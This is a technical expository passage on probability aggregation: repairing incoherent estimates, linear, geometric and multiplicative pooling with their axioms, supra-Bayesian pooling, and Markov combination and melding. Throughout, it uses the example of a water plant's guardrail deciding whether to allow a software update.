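Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, used a method of this kind on college students' estimates for weather events. None of the students' estimates were coherent, but there were coherent figures close to them. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, considered a panel whose members judge different but overlapping events. Their *coherent approximation principle* picks the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total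 squared distance from everyone's estimates. When all the members are coherent and judge the same events, the result is the plain average of their estimates.

The principle suits partial theories because a model with no probability for an event adds nothing to the total. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* recommends this kind of method because it lets experts choose which events to assess. Averaging each event separately can fail when some probabilities are missing. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with three judges who are each coherent but skip some events. The average probability for two events happening together comes out higher than the average for one of them alone.

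Moving to the nearest coherent set also improves accuracy in the limited sense that it lowers the total Brier score whatever happens. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. At the plant, the repair lowers the total by 0.005 if the update is sound or causes harm, and by 0.105 if the operators catch a fault. Hess and Levine generalize this with a theorem that matches every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts to its own measure of distance. With the measure that matches the logarithmic score, P(F) and P(H) both become 0.143 instead of 0.15.

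The guarantee applies only to the total, so the repair can make an individual forecast worse. If harm occurs, the original 0.20 for H was closer to the truth than the repaired 0.15. This matters because a guardrail acts on P(H) alone. Suppose the software model gave P(F) = 0.01 and the incident records gave P(H) = 0.08. The repair would set both to 0.045, and the update would meet the limit of 0.05 even though the only model that measures harm directly puts its probability above that limit.

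Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of forecasts by students, basketball fans and homeowners in Houston. The panels had 17 to 47 members, and each member judged 10 simple events and 24 compound ones, such as one event happening without another. The average Brier scores were as follows.

| Subject | Original forecasts | Each person repaired separately | Plain average | Whole panel repaired together |
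|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing the whole panel together gave the best score in all five sets. Theory guarantees that this method beats the original forecasts and the plain average, so we learn only the size of the gain from those comparisons. The gain over the plain average ranged from 0.005 to 0.041. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the original forecasts for stocks and for house prices and pollution. The gains may be smaller for models that start out better than these forecasters.

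A second measure was the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that didn't. On this measure, repairing each person's forecasts separately did better than repairing the whole panel's together in four of the five sets.

### Redundant claims

The nearest coherent set depends on how each model's claims are listed. Suppose the software model's list includes a 0.90 chance of no fault as well as the 0.10 chance of a fault. The extra claim adds no information, but it makes the model's estimate of P(F) count twice in the sum of squares, and the repaired values of P(F) and P(H) fall from 0.15 to 0.133.

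Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, proves that this kind of problem arises with every smooth measure of distance. In one example, exactly one of three events will happen. The first forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The second gives the first two events 0.2 and 0.6, which implies 0.2 for the third. With squared distance, the combined probability of the third event is 0.35 if the second forecaster states that 0.2 and 0.425 if not. Deleting redundant claims only partly solves the problem, because with three or more outcomes the answer can depend on which claim the analyst deletes.

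Pettigrew proposes filling in each forecaster's missing probabilities before pooling, using the least opinionated values that fit the stated ones. This method is meant for attributing an opinion to a group, such as a team that has written a scientific paper, and it suits the water plant badly. If the analyst has no other information, the operations model gets a P(F) of 0.50 and the incident-records model gets 0.47. Averaging these with the software model's 0.10 gives 0.36, which comes mostly from numbers that nobody estimated.

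### Repairing before or after pooling

When several models are incoherent and also disagree, the analyst can repair each one and then pool them, or pool them and then repair the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that the order can matter. In the paper's example, two experts judge whether the next flu pandemic will come in 2019. The first, with weight 0.4, gives 0.5 for yes and 0.1 for no. The second, with weight 0.6, gives 0.2 for yes and 0.6 for no. The order makes no difference here if the analyst repairs by squared distance and pools by weighted average, because the probability of yes is 0.46 either way.

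Another way to repair the figures is to scale each expert's pair so that it adds up to one. This gives the nearest coherent set as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Combined with a weighted average, it gives 0.48 if the analyst repairs first and 0.44 if the analyst pools first. The order does not matter with geometric pooling, which raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and then rescales. Both orders then give 0.50.

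Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distance measures, only squared distance matches averaging and only Kullback-Leibler divergence matches geometric pooling. These matches hold even if the analyst repairs and pools the experts' figures in a single step, as the coherent approximation principle does. For geometric pooling, the match depends on measuring the divergence from the coherent set to the experts' figures, not the reverse.

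These proofs cover only lists of events of which exactly one happens. When events overlap, averaging and squared distance still agree, but the geometric method can give two answers, such as 0.398 and 0.390 in one of Pettigrew's examples. Pettigrew counts this as a reason to prefer averaging with squared distance, but the difference is small, and someone with a good reason to multiply probabilities could accept it. Mismatched methods are a bigger problem for a guardrail, since changing only the order in the flu example moves the estimate by four percentage points.

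### The cost of checking

A joint distribution over n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 variables that is about 10⁹⁰, and *Probable Probabilities* points out that this exceeds estimates of the number of elementary particles in the universe. Some methods avoid listing every combination, but the problem is still NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If every claim has a probability of 1, the problem is to decide whether a set of logical sentences can all be true.

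Predd and colleagues save time by working on small groups of related claims, such as two events and their conjunction. Their algorithm repairs one group at a time and cycles through the groups until the probabilities settle, which took at most 10 rounds in their tests. It processed 1,598 stock forecasts in about 10 seconds on a 1 GHz computer, while Osherson and Vardi's earlier algorithm took hours. The total Brier score never gets worse from one round to the next, so stopping early can't leave it worse than it was at the start.

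The final figures may still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose each of the three pumps runs with probability 0.5, and each pair runs together with probability 0.10. These are the earlier impossible figures in another form. Each group of two pumps and their conjunction passes the check, so the algorithm leaves all the figures unchanged. A contradiction within one small group is enough to make the whole set incoherent, but the set can also be incoherent without one.

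### Repair or investigate

Repair also hides the reason for a conflict. The conflict at the water plant has at least three possible reasons. If the vendor's tests miss faults, the true P(F) may be 0.20 or more and P(H) may be 0.20. If the similar plants have worse software, their record doesn't apply here and P(H) lies between 0 and 0.10. If the records include unsafe water that had nothing to do with an update, the same name is being used for two different events. None of these explanations supports the repaired figure of 0.15, which is a compromise between them.

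The repaired figures imply something that was in none of the models. If P(F) and P(H) are both 0.15, every fault leads to harm, so the operators never catch one. The repair method causes this, because the nearest coherent set always lies on the edge of the coherent region, where a fault and harm always occur together. Anyone who used the repaired figures to plan staffing would conclude that the control room is useless against faulty updates.

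The choice between repair and investigation depends largely on whether chance could explain the conflict. Suppose the incident figure comes from 4 harms in 20 updates. If the true rate were 0.10, the highest the software model allows, 20 updates would produce at least 4 harms about 13 percent of the time. Sampling error is therefore a plausible explanation, and repair is reasonable.

The repair should give more weight to figures that rest on more data. Hess and Levine show that if each figure is a frequency from independent trials, one weighted version of the method gives the coherent probabilities that make the observed counts most likely. If the software figure came from 40 faults in 400 updates, the repaired value would be 44 in 420, or about 0.105. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* argues for weighting partly because forecasters can also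 differ in credibility for other reasons.

If the incident figure came from 40 harms in 200 updates instead, the probability of a result at least that bad would be less than 1 in 10,000. Chance would then be a poor explanation, so the analyst should keep both original figures and look for the cause. The analyst can store the figures in a probabilistic dependency graph, a notation that can hold conflicting claims. Until the analyst finds the cause, the cautious choice is to block the update, because if the vendor's tests are at fault, the probability of harm may be four times the plant's limit.

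## Pooling rival estimates of the same event

Models that each pass the coherence check can still give different probabilities for the same event. At the water plant, the software and operations models, joined under independence, give a probability of harm (H) of 0.02, while the incident-records model gives 0.20. The owner needs one figure to compare with the limit of 0.05. A *pooling rule* is a formula that combines rival figures into one. For these two figures, the three best-known rules give results ranging from 0.005 to 0.34.

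### Three rules

Let an outcome, s, be one combination of the variables' values, and let P₁(s) to Pₙ(s) be the probabilities that n models give it. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average,

P(s) = w₁P₁(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. *Geometric pooling*, also called logarithmic pooling, uses the same kind of weights as powers:

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ.

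*Multiplicative pooling* multiplies the probabilities at full strength and divides by P₀, the prior that all the models started from:

P(s) = c × P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s) / P₀(s)ⁿ⁻¹.

In the last two formulas, c rescales the results so they add up to one. The division in the last formula is necessary because every model's figure already contains the prior, and the product should contain it only once.

With only two outcomes, harm and no harm, the arithmetic is easier in odds. The two reports correspond to odds of 1 to 49 and 1 to 4, and their product is 1 to 196. Geometric pooling with equal weights takes the square root of that product, which gives odds of 1 to 14. Multiplicative pooling divides the product by the prior odds.

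| Rule | Pooled probability of harm | Guardrail with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.11 | Blocks |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.067 | Blocks |
| Multiplicative, prior of 0.50 | 0.005 | Allows |
| Multiplicative, prior of 0.01 | 0.34 | Blocks |

The multiplicative results lie outside the range of the two reports because this rule treats each report as separate evidence. With a prior of 0.01, a report of 0.02 doubles the odds of harm and a report of 0.20 multiplies them by about 25, so together they multiply the odds by about 50. With a prior of 0.50, both reports are evidence against harm. Someone who multiplies the two reports and forgets the prior is in effect using a prior of 0.50. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (Razo and Cohen, 2026) warns about this mistake, which counts the shared prior twice.

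Razo and Cohen also explain when each kind of multiplication makes sense. Two opinions about the same question should each get a power of one half. Separate factors should each get a power of one, because a factor that carries no information should change nothing. For example, suppose the prior is even, the first model estimates 0.02, and the second has no information and so gives 0.50. Multiplicative pooling leaves the estimate at 0.02, while geometric pooling raises it to 0.125 and linear pooling to 0.26. A wrong choice of power affects a guardrail, because a guardrail compares a total probability with a limit, but it doesn't affect a system that only picks the likeliest outcome, since the power never changes which outcome that is.

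### Five requirements

Since no formula is obviously right, researchers often start from requirements, called axioms, and work out which formulas meet them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main axioms. Below, F(P₁, …, Pₙ) is the pooled distribution P, and A and B are events. The likelihood function L(s) gives the probability of some new evidence under outcome s. Pᴸ is P after a Bayesian update on that evidence, so Pᴸ(s) is P(s) × L(s), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

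| Axiom | In symbols | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventwise independence | P(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)) | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimity | If P₁ = … = Pₙ, then P = P₁ | Yes | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴸ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | No | No | Yes |
| Preservation of independence | If Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A) × Pᵢ(B) for every i, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | No | No | No |

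*Eventwise independence* means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the models' probabilities for that event, through some function D_A. The statistician Kevin McConway showed that this is equivalent to the *marginalization property*, which means that dropping some events before pooling gives the same answer as dropping them afterwards. Dietrich and List defend eventwise independence on practical grounds. It lets the analyst pool one event at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing the pooled probability of unsafe water by adding a question about power cuts.

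*Unanimity*, the requirement that the pooled probability match any probability all the models share, fails when the models have different evidence. If two models each give a harm probability of 0.20 and the prior is 0.01, multiplicative pooling gives 0.86. That is the right answer if each model's estimate rests on independent evidence that raises the odds about 25 times. Dietrich and List make the same point with a panel of climate experts who all arrive at 0.9 from private information. The panel's figure should be higher than 0.9 because the experts together know more than any one of them.

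*External Bayesianity*, which Albert Madansky proposed in 1964, applies to evidence that every model receives. It requires that updating the models and then pooling them give the same result as pooling them and then updating. Otherwise, a vendor could influence the guardrail by choosing when to release a test report. *Individualwise Bayesianity* applies to evidence that only one model receives. It requires that updating that model before pooling give the same result as updating the pool afterwards.

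*Preservation of independence* requires that two events be independent under the pooled distribution if they are independent under every model. The only linear, geometric or multiplicative rules that meet this requirement for all events are those that copy a single model. Dietrich and List doubt that it should hold in general, since two events can be independent by numerical accident. They find it more plausible when the independence comes from the causal structure, as with two pumps on separate power supplies. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) defines a weaker axiom for such cases. Geometric pooling keeps two variables independent if they are independent under every model, and multiplicative pooling does so if they are also independent under the prior.

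### What the theorems prove

János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes and a rule defined for every combination of probability distributions.

The proof starts with the case in which every model gives the same outcome probability 1. By unanimity the pooled probability of that outcome is also 1, so every event that excludes it gets 0. The pool must therefore give 0 to any event that all the models give 0. Now take two outcomes, A and B, out of at least three. If the models give A the figures x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and give B zero, the pooled probability of "A or B" is D_A(x). If they give B the figures x and give A zero, it is D_B(x). The models' figures for "A or B" are x in both cases, so D_A and D_B must be the same function, D.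 If the models give A the figures x and B the figures y, the pooled probabilities add up correctly only if D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums with no negative weights. Since D is 1 when every model gives 1, the weights add up to 1.

The theorem requires the leftover outcome. If the models cover only harm and no harm, geometric pooling also meets both axioms, so the theorem gives no reason to average the models' estimates of a single yes-or-no event. It applies only when the models describe harm in more detail.

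Geometric pooling has a less satisfying theorem. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that it follows from external Bayesianity if, before rescaling, the pooled figure for each outcome depends only on the models' figures for that outcome, through a function that is the same for every outcome. Without this restriction, the weights could depend on the models' opinions. Genest, McConway and Mark Schervish showed in 1986 that geometric pooling also follows when the function varies between outcomes, provided the rule meets unanimity as well. Koliander and colleagues state both results for continuous quantities to which every model gives a positive density. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions technical and conclude that geometric pooling still has no fully compelling derivation from axioms.

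Dietrich and List prove that when every model gives every outcome a positive probability, the multiplicative rules are the only pooling rules that satisfy a single axiom, individualwise Bayesianity. Their proof starts with models that treat all outcomes as equally probable, then introduces each model's actual probabilities in turn as if they were new evidence. By the axiom, each step multiplies the pool by that model's probabilities. The only remaining choice is how to pool these initial uniform models, which the shared prior determines.

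No pooling rule can have all of these properties at once. Koliander and colleagues prove that a rule with both eventwise independence and external Bayesianity must be a dictatorship, meaning that it copies one model's probabilities and discards the rest. Their proof covers continuous quantities and extends an earlier result by Genest. A rule with both eventwise independence and preservation of independence must also be a dictatorship. Dictatorship meets ten of the twelve axioms in their survey, more than any other rule, so counting axioms is a poor way to choose a rule.

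### Pooling before or after an alarm

A small example shows why linear pooling violates external Bayesianity. Suppose one theory of the plant assigns a probability of 0.9 to an alarm and 0.1 to harm given an alarm. A second theory assigns 0.1 to an alarm and 0.9 to harm given an alarm. Then an alarm sounds.

If the guardrail updates each theory on the alarm and then takes the plain average, the probability of harm is 0.50. If it averages first and then updates, the probability is 0.18. "Alarm and harm" has a probability of 0.09 under both theories, so its average is also 0.09, and dividing that by the average probability of an alarm, 0.50, gives 0.18. Whatever the weights, the two orders agree in this example only if one theory has all the weight, which is the dictatorship in the theorem.

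The 0.18 is correct if the weights are the probabilities that each theory is true, because it is the result of Bayesian model averaging. The alarm changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, so the updated average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The 0.50 comes from using the old weights. Old weights can also make a guardrail too lenient. If the theory that better predicted the alarm also gave harm a probability of 0.9, the correct figure would be 0.82, but the old weights would still give 0.50.

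Geometric pooling gives 0.50 in both orders. It meets the axiom, but only because its weights don't shift toward the theory that better predicted the alarm. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that external Bayesianity is not an appealing requirement when the sources start from different priors, and proposes a weaker version that linear pooling satisfies. That seems right for theories that compete to be the true one. The guardrail then needs a way to update the weights, and a rule in which the order of updating never matters would prevent it.

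### Splitting harm into routes

Geometric pooling fails in its own way because it violates eventwise independence. Suppose unsafe water can reach customers by two routes, the pumps or the chlorine dosing. Two models each give a total harm probability of 0.20. The first splits it into 0.19 for the pumps and 0.01 for the dosing, and the second does the reverse.

The geometric average for each route is the square root of 0.19 × 0.01, or about 0.044. The average for no harm is 0.80. After rescaling, the total probability of harm is 0.098, less than half the probability under either model. If the analyst had asked only about harm in general, the pooled probability would have been 0.20. With a more extreme disagreement, 0.1999 against 0.0001, the total falls to 0.011. The guardrail would then allow the update, although the probability of harm is four times the limit under both models.

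The probability from multiplicative pooling can drop in the same way. With an even prior over the listed outcomes, the pooled probability of harm is 0.059 if the models give only total harm and 0.006 if they split harm into the two original routes. The lower figure can be right when each model is based on separate evidence against the other's route, but it is hard to defend when both models are based on the same records and differ only on the mechanism.

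Linear pooling gives 0.20 however finely the analyst divides up the harm. This is the marginalization property, and it is an advantage for a guardrail because engineers can always describe an accident in more detail. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, nevertheless count the property as a fault. They cite the statistician Dennis Lindley's point that the full distributions contain more information than the totals. In their example, someone asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. Both professors favor New Jersey, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.90, but the second is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A rule with fixed weights can't use that answer to discount the second professor.

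The example is a good reason to read a model's details before setting its weight, but it doesn't justify letting those details lower a total that is the same in every model.

### When models skip events

Even linear pooling can give incoherent probabilities when some models don't cover every event, as in Predd and colleagues' example of the three judges. At the plant, the two estimates of H average 0.11, but P(F) stays at 0.10 because only the software model covers a faulty update (F). The pooled probability of harm is then higher than the probability of the fault it requires.

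The contradiction arises because the incident-records model counts toward the average for H but not for F. An estimate of 0.20 for H implies a P(F) of at least 0.20. Including that figure would raise the average for F to at least 0.15 and remove the contradiction. An average of coherent models is guaranteed to be coherent only if every model covers all the events and each model's weight is the same for every event. Dietrich and List point out that this also rules out giving experts more weight on events within their own field, because the resulting averages may not add up as probabilities must.

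The classical theorems also assume that the models give probabilities for every logical combination of the events, which real panels almost never do. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part one* (2014), Dietrich and List instead allow any list of events that includes the negation of each event on it. They call such a list an *agenda* and ask on which agendas linear pooling is still the only option.

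The answer depends on how strictly the pool must preserve agreement among the models. Under the strictest version, if every model's figures are consistent with some combination of the events being certain, the pooled figures must be too. If the pool must meet this requirement and eventwise independence, linear pooling is the only option on every *non-nested* agenda with more than four events that are neither certain nor impossible. An agenda is nested if its events, apart from negations, form a chain in which each implies the next. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) adapts this result to a framework in which the events are logical formulas.

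A second version applies only to conditional certainties among the listed events, such as "if F, then H". Pooling must then be linear if the agenda is *non-simple*, meaning that it contains three or more events that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped. The weakest version requires only that the pool keep a certainty about a listed event that all the models share. This forces linear pooling only if the agenda is *path-connected*, meaning that a chain of implications leads from any event to any other, where each step may use further listed events as assumptions. Path-connectedness is enough to force it if the agenda also contains three or more possible events of which exactly one must happen.

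For the plant, the agenda is F, M (the operators miss a fault), H and their negations. It is non-nested, and it is non-simple because F, M and "not H" cannot all be true, although any two of them can be true together. The analyst must therefore use linear pooling under either of the stricter versions. No chain leads from "not F" to F, so the agenda is not path-connected and the weakest version permits other rules. One such rule assigns each of F, M and H the lowest probability that any model gives it. If the models are coherent, those three minimums are too.

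Taking the highest figure for each event, as a cautious owner might prefer, can produce an impossible combination. Suppose one model is certain that the update is faulty and that the operators will catch the fault. A second is certain that the update is sound and that the operators would miss any fault. The highest figures are then 1 for F, 1 for M and 0 for H, which cannot all be true.

These theorems still assume that every model covers the whole agenda, so they do not resolve the contradiction between 0.11 and 0.10. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) write in *Opinion Pooling* that recent work has only begun to address some cases, including groups whose members consider overlapping but different propositions.

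### Pooling the premises

Another approach, developed by Dietrich and List in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (2014), is to pool probabilities only for basic events, which they call *premises*, and derive the rest from those. They require eventwise independence only for the premises. In their example, a group pools its probabilities for rain and for heat, then uses the results and an estimate of how strongly rain and heat are correlated to derive the probability of both together. The analyst has to decide which events are basic, since no purely formal test can settle it.

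If F, M and H are all premises, and the pooling rule keeps every certainty on which the models agree, the rule must be linear on all three. If only F and M are premises, the rule must treat both alike but need not be linear. For example, it could take the median of three models' estimates.

The guardrail's decision can depend on which probabilities the analyst averages. Suppose two models both treat F and M as independent. The first gives P(F) = 0.05 and P(M) = 0.10, so H is 0.005. The second gives P(F) = 0.25 and P(M) = 0.50, so H is 0.125. Averaging the two estimates of H gives 0.065, and the guardrail blocks the update. Averaging the premises instead gives P(F) = 0.15 and P(M) = 0.30. If the analyst still treats F and M as independent, H is 0.045, and the update goes ahead.

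The correct figure depends on whether the models' disagreements about the software and the operators are related. If one model is right about both, the high figures for F and M are either both right or both wrong, and 0.065 is the correct average. A fault would then be evidence for the second model and so make a missed alarm more likely, even though both models treat the two events as independent. If the disagreements are unrelated, the first model could be right about F and the second about M. All four combinations are then equally likely, and 0.045 is correct.

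Kyburg and Pittarelli show how averaging two models can go wrong when neither is right. In their example, someone knows that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that the tosses are independent. Averaging the distributions for 0.1 and 0.5 gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. An opponent can offer this person a pair of bets that look fair at these probabilities but lose the person money on average if the true chance is strictly between 0.1 and 0.5. The expected loss is largest, at 10 dollars a round, when the chance is 0.3, and it is zero when the chance is exactly 0.1 or 0.5, so that one of the two models is right.

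Premise-based pooling also has a practical drawback at the plant. If F and M are the only premises, the calculation leaves out the direct estimate of H from the incident records, which is the only estimate that comes from counting actual harm.

### Must a pool behave like one rational believer?

The choice of axioms depends on what a pooled probability is, which is disputed. If it is the belief of a single rational agent, it should be coherent and be updated on evidence by Bayes' rule, but a summary of several opinions need not meet these requirements. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that no rule suits every occasion, and they distinguish between pooling to inform a policymaker, to assess a group's track record, and to act on behalf of a group that counts as an agent. Genest and James Zidek's 1986 review, still a standard reference, covered both groups that seek a consensus and decision makers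 who consult experts.

A guardrail is closer to the decision maker. It acts on its probability estimate many times, so incoherent probabilities or a result that depends on when a report arrives can cause harm. This doesn't settle which formula to use. Pettigrew lists objections to linear pooling, including that it conflicts with conditioning and can lose independence that the models agree on, but does not treat the mathematics as decisive. Pettigrew argues that the theorems matching each pooling rule with a measure of distance support no conclusion on their own and only extend an existing argument for the rule or the measure. Koliander and colleagues' results don't settle the choice either. Linear and geometric pooling both minimize the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pool and the models, but in opposite directions, so requiring the pool to stay close to the models does not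 favor either rule.

A more direct argument for averaging is based on accuracy. When a forecast's expected Brier score is calculated from a model's probabilities, it gets worse with the squared distance between the forecast and those probabilities. Replacing a forecast that is not a weighted average of the models with the nearest weighted average brings it closer to every model, so its expected score improves under each. For the plant's two reports of 0.02 and 0.20, this counts against both multiplicative results. Under either model, 0.20 has a better expected score than 0.34, and 0.02 has a better one than 0.005. But each model's expectation leaves out the other's evidence. If the evidence is separate, the combined figure should be able to be higher or lower than both reports, and the argument loses its force.

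Lindley treated the experts' probabilities as data, an approach that Peter Morris had introduced in 1974 and that is now called *supra-Bayesian* pooling. The decision maker has a prior for harm and a model of how likely each set of reports would be with and without harm. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of harm given the reports, P(H | P₁, …, Pₙ), as it would for instrument readings.

Suppose the owner's prior for harm is 0.01, and the incident-records model gave figures near 0.20 before 30 percent of harmful updates and 10 percent of harmless ones. A new report of 0.20 then triples the odds of harm, which raises the probability to about 0.03. Taking the report at face value would have raised it to 0.20. A supra-Bayesian guardrail can correct for a model that exaggerates, and it can also raise its estimate after a low figure from a model that usually gives even lower ones.

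This approach also explains when some of the simpler rules are correct. Koliander and colleagues show that if the models update the same prior on observations that are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule produces multiplicative pooling. In a standard model with normally distributed errors and dependent observations, the same kind of formula applies, but the dependence determines the exponents. The decision maker doesn't need to impose the axioms, because the right rule follows from what the reports mean.

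Dietrich and List object that the supra-Bayesian approach needs a probability for every possible set of reports under every outcome, and that it is unclear where such a model would come from or how a group could agree on it. A guardrail has one owner, so agreement is less of a problem than lack of data. The figure of 30 percent of harmful updates is meaningful only if there have been enough harmful updates to count. For rare disasters, the owner would have to guess how the models behave beforehand. The supra-Bayesian approach is the best account of what a pooled probability should be, but a guardrail will often have to use a simpler rule whose assumptions roughly fit the case.

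### Choosing a rule for harm

Linear pooling suits rival theories when one of them is true, as with two accounts of why the vendor's last update failed. Each theory's weight should be its posterior probability, updated as evidence arrives. Linear pooling is also the safest default when nobody knows how the models' estimates were produced. The pooled probability of harm is never below the lowest estimate, and describing the routes to harm in more detail does not change it.

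Geometric pooling suits models based on different interpretations of the same evidence, when none of them could be the whole truth. For example, two analysts might build separate fault models from one set of test results. The owner should fix the list of outcomes in advance and also pool the total probability of harm directly. If every model puts the total at 0.20 but pooling the individual outcomes gives 0.098, the guardrail should use 0.20. If any model gives an outcome zero probability, the outcome's pooled probability is also zero, whatever the other models give, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference*.

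Engineers who track aircraft and ships with several sensors face a similar choice. According to Koliander and colleagues, geometric pooling is more sensitive to sensors that miss a target, while linear pooling is more sensitive to sensors that report one that isn't there. Missing a hazard is usually the worse error for a guardrail, which is another reason to prefer linear pooling when the case is unclear.

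Multiplicative pooling suits models with separate evidence and a known common prior. An inspection of the code and an unrelated test of the pumps could both raise the odds of harm, and averaging would discard part of this evidence. When some of the evidence overlaps, the powers should add up to between one and the number of models. Roche (2019) notes in *Composite Bayesian inference* that powers adding up to one implicitly assume maximum redundancy, which makes the result cautious, while giving every model a full power of one can make it overconfident. "Cautious" here means less extreme, so a cautious estimate can understate the risk. With a prior of 0.01, the cautious estimate for the plant is 0.067, while full powers give 0.34.

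The three pooling rules give different probabilities of harm for the plant's two reports, but the guardrail should block the update under any of them if the owner's updates have rarely caused harm. Linear and geometric pooling with equal weights both give a probability above the limit of 0.05. Multiplicative pooling does too, unless the prior probability of harm was above about 0.09, and an owner with that record has no reason to start from a prior that high.

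## Joining models that cover different variables

The water plant's software model covers faults (F) and its operations model covers missed alarms (M), so the guardrail has to join them to get a probability of harm (H). Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.02, but this assumes that F and M are independent. The guardrail can get a better estimate if both models also include a variable that affects F and M.

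### Multiplying along the shared variable

Suppose both models cover whether the plant's control network is overloaded during the installation (S). An overload can corrupt the update as it loads and can also delay the alarms. In both models, the probability of an overload is 0.20.

| | Network overloaded (S) | Network normal (not S) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, from the software model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
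| Missed alarm, from the operations model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If a model p covers A and S, a model q covers S and B, and the two agree on S, the rule for joining them is

P(A, S, B) = p(A, S) × q(S, B) / p(S).

The rule divides by the probability of S because both models contain it and the product should contain it only once. For the plant, the rule gives 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 with an overload and 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 without one, which add up to 0.040. That is twice the figure from simple multiplication, because an overload makes both a fault and a missed alarm more likely. The total is still under the limit of 0.05, so the update goes ahead.

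The joint distribution reproduces both models exactly, but it also assumes that A carries no further information about B once S is known. Neither model makes this assumption, and without it the figures in the table are compatible with any harm probability from 0 to 0.10.

The assumption fails if some other cause affects both parts. Suppose half of all overloads come from a failing network switch. In those overloads, the probability of a fault is 0.50 and that of a missed alarm is 0.90. In other overloads, they are 0.10 and 0.30. The averages are 0.30 and 0.60, so both models are right about everything they cover. But the probability of both happening during an overload is half of 0.45 plus half of 0.03, or 0.24, while the joining rule gives 0.18. The true probability of harm is 0.052, so the guardrail should have blocked the update.

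More code tests or drills would not expose this error, because each model is already accurate on its own. The plant needs either records of faults and alarms from the same installations or models that both cover the switch. If both models covered the switch, the shared part would include its state and the rule would give 0.052. The rule can also overstate the harm, as it does if operators watch their screens more closely when they distrust an update.

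### Markov combination

Statisticians call this rule *Markov combination*. Philip Dawid and Steffen Lauritzen introduced it in 1993, and Sofia Massa and Lauritzen developed it further in 2010. According to *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie, Presanis and colleagues, 2016), it has the highest entropy of all the joint distributions that reproduce the original models. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so in this sense the rule adds as little as possible to what the models contain. The result is not necessarily cautious, since at the plant the highest-entropy answer is 0.040 but the models also allow 0.10.

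*Markov Combinations of Discrete Statistical Models* (Marigliano and Riccomagno, 2025) describes the rule as a way of drawing samples. One draws a case from the first model, then draws a case from the second model among those with the same value of S. At the plant, this means joining the record of one installation to the record of a different shift on which the network load was the same. Because the two records come from different days, the combined record loses anything other than the load that linked the fault to the missed alarm on a particular day.

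The models don't have to use the same categories for the shared variable. If one model has five levels of network load and the other has three, the analyst can map both sets of levels onto "overloaded" and "normal" and join the models on those two categories.

The two models do have to agree on the probability of overload, S. Suppose the operations model gave a probability of 0.40, based on the shift logs, and everything else in the two columns stayed the same. The probability of harm would then be 0.040 using the software model's figure for S and 0.075 using the operations model's. Marigliano and Riccomagno define an "upper" combination that keeps both results as candidates. Their "lower" combination, for models with adjustable parameters, keeps only the settings at which the two models agree.

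### Markov melding

Goudie and colleagues instead replace both figures for S with a single pooled one before joining the models, a method they call *Markov melding*:

P(A, S, B) = p_pool(S) × p(A | S) × q(B | S).

Each model keeps its conditional probabilities, such as the 0.30 probability of a fault during an overload. Its overall probabilities change because overloads are now more or less common than in the original model. The altered model is the closest to the original, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, of all models with the new probability of S.

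Any pooling rule can supply p_pool(S), and for the plant the choice decides the outcome.

| Source of the probability of an overload | P(S) | P(H) | Guardrail with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software model alone | 0.20 | 0.040 | Allows |
| Operations model alone | 0.40 | 0.075 | Blocks |
| Linear pooling, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.058 | Blocks |
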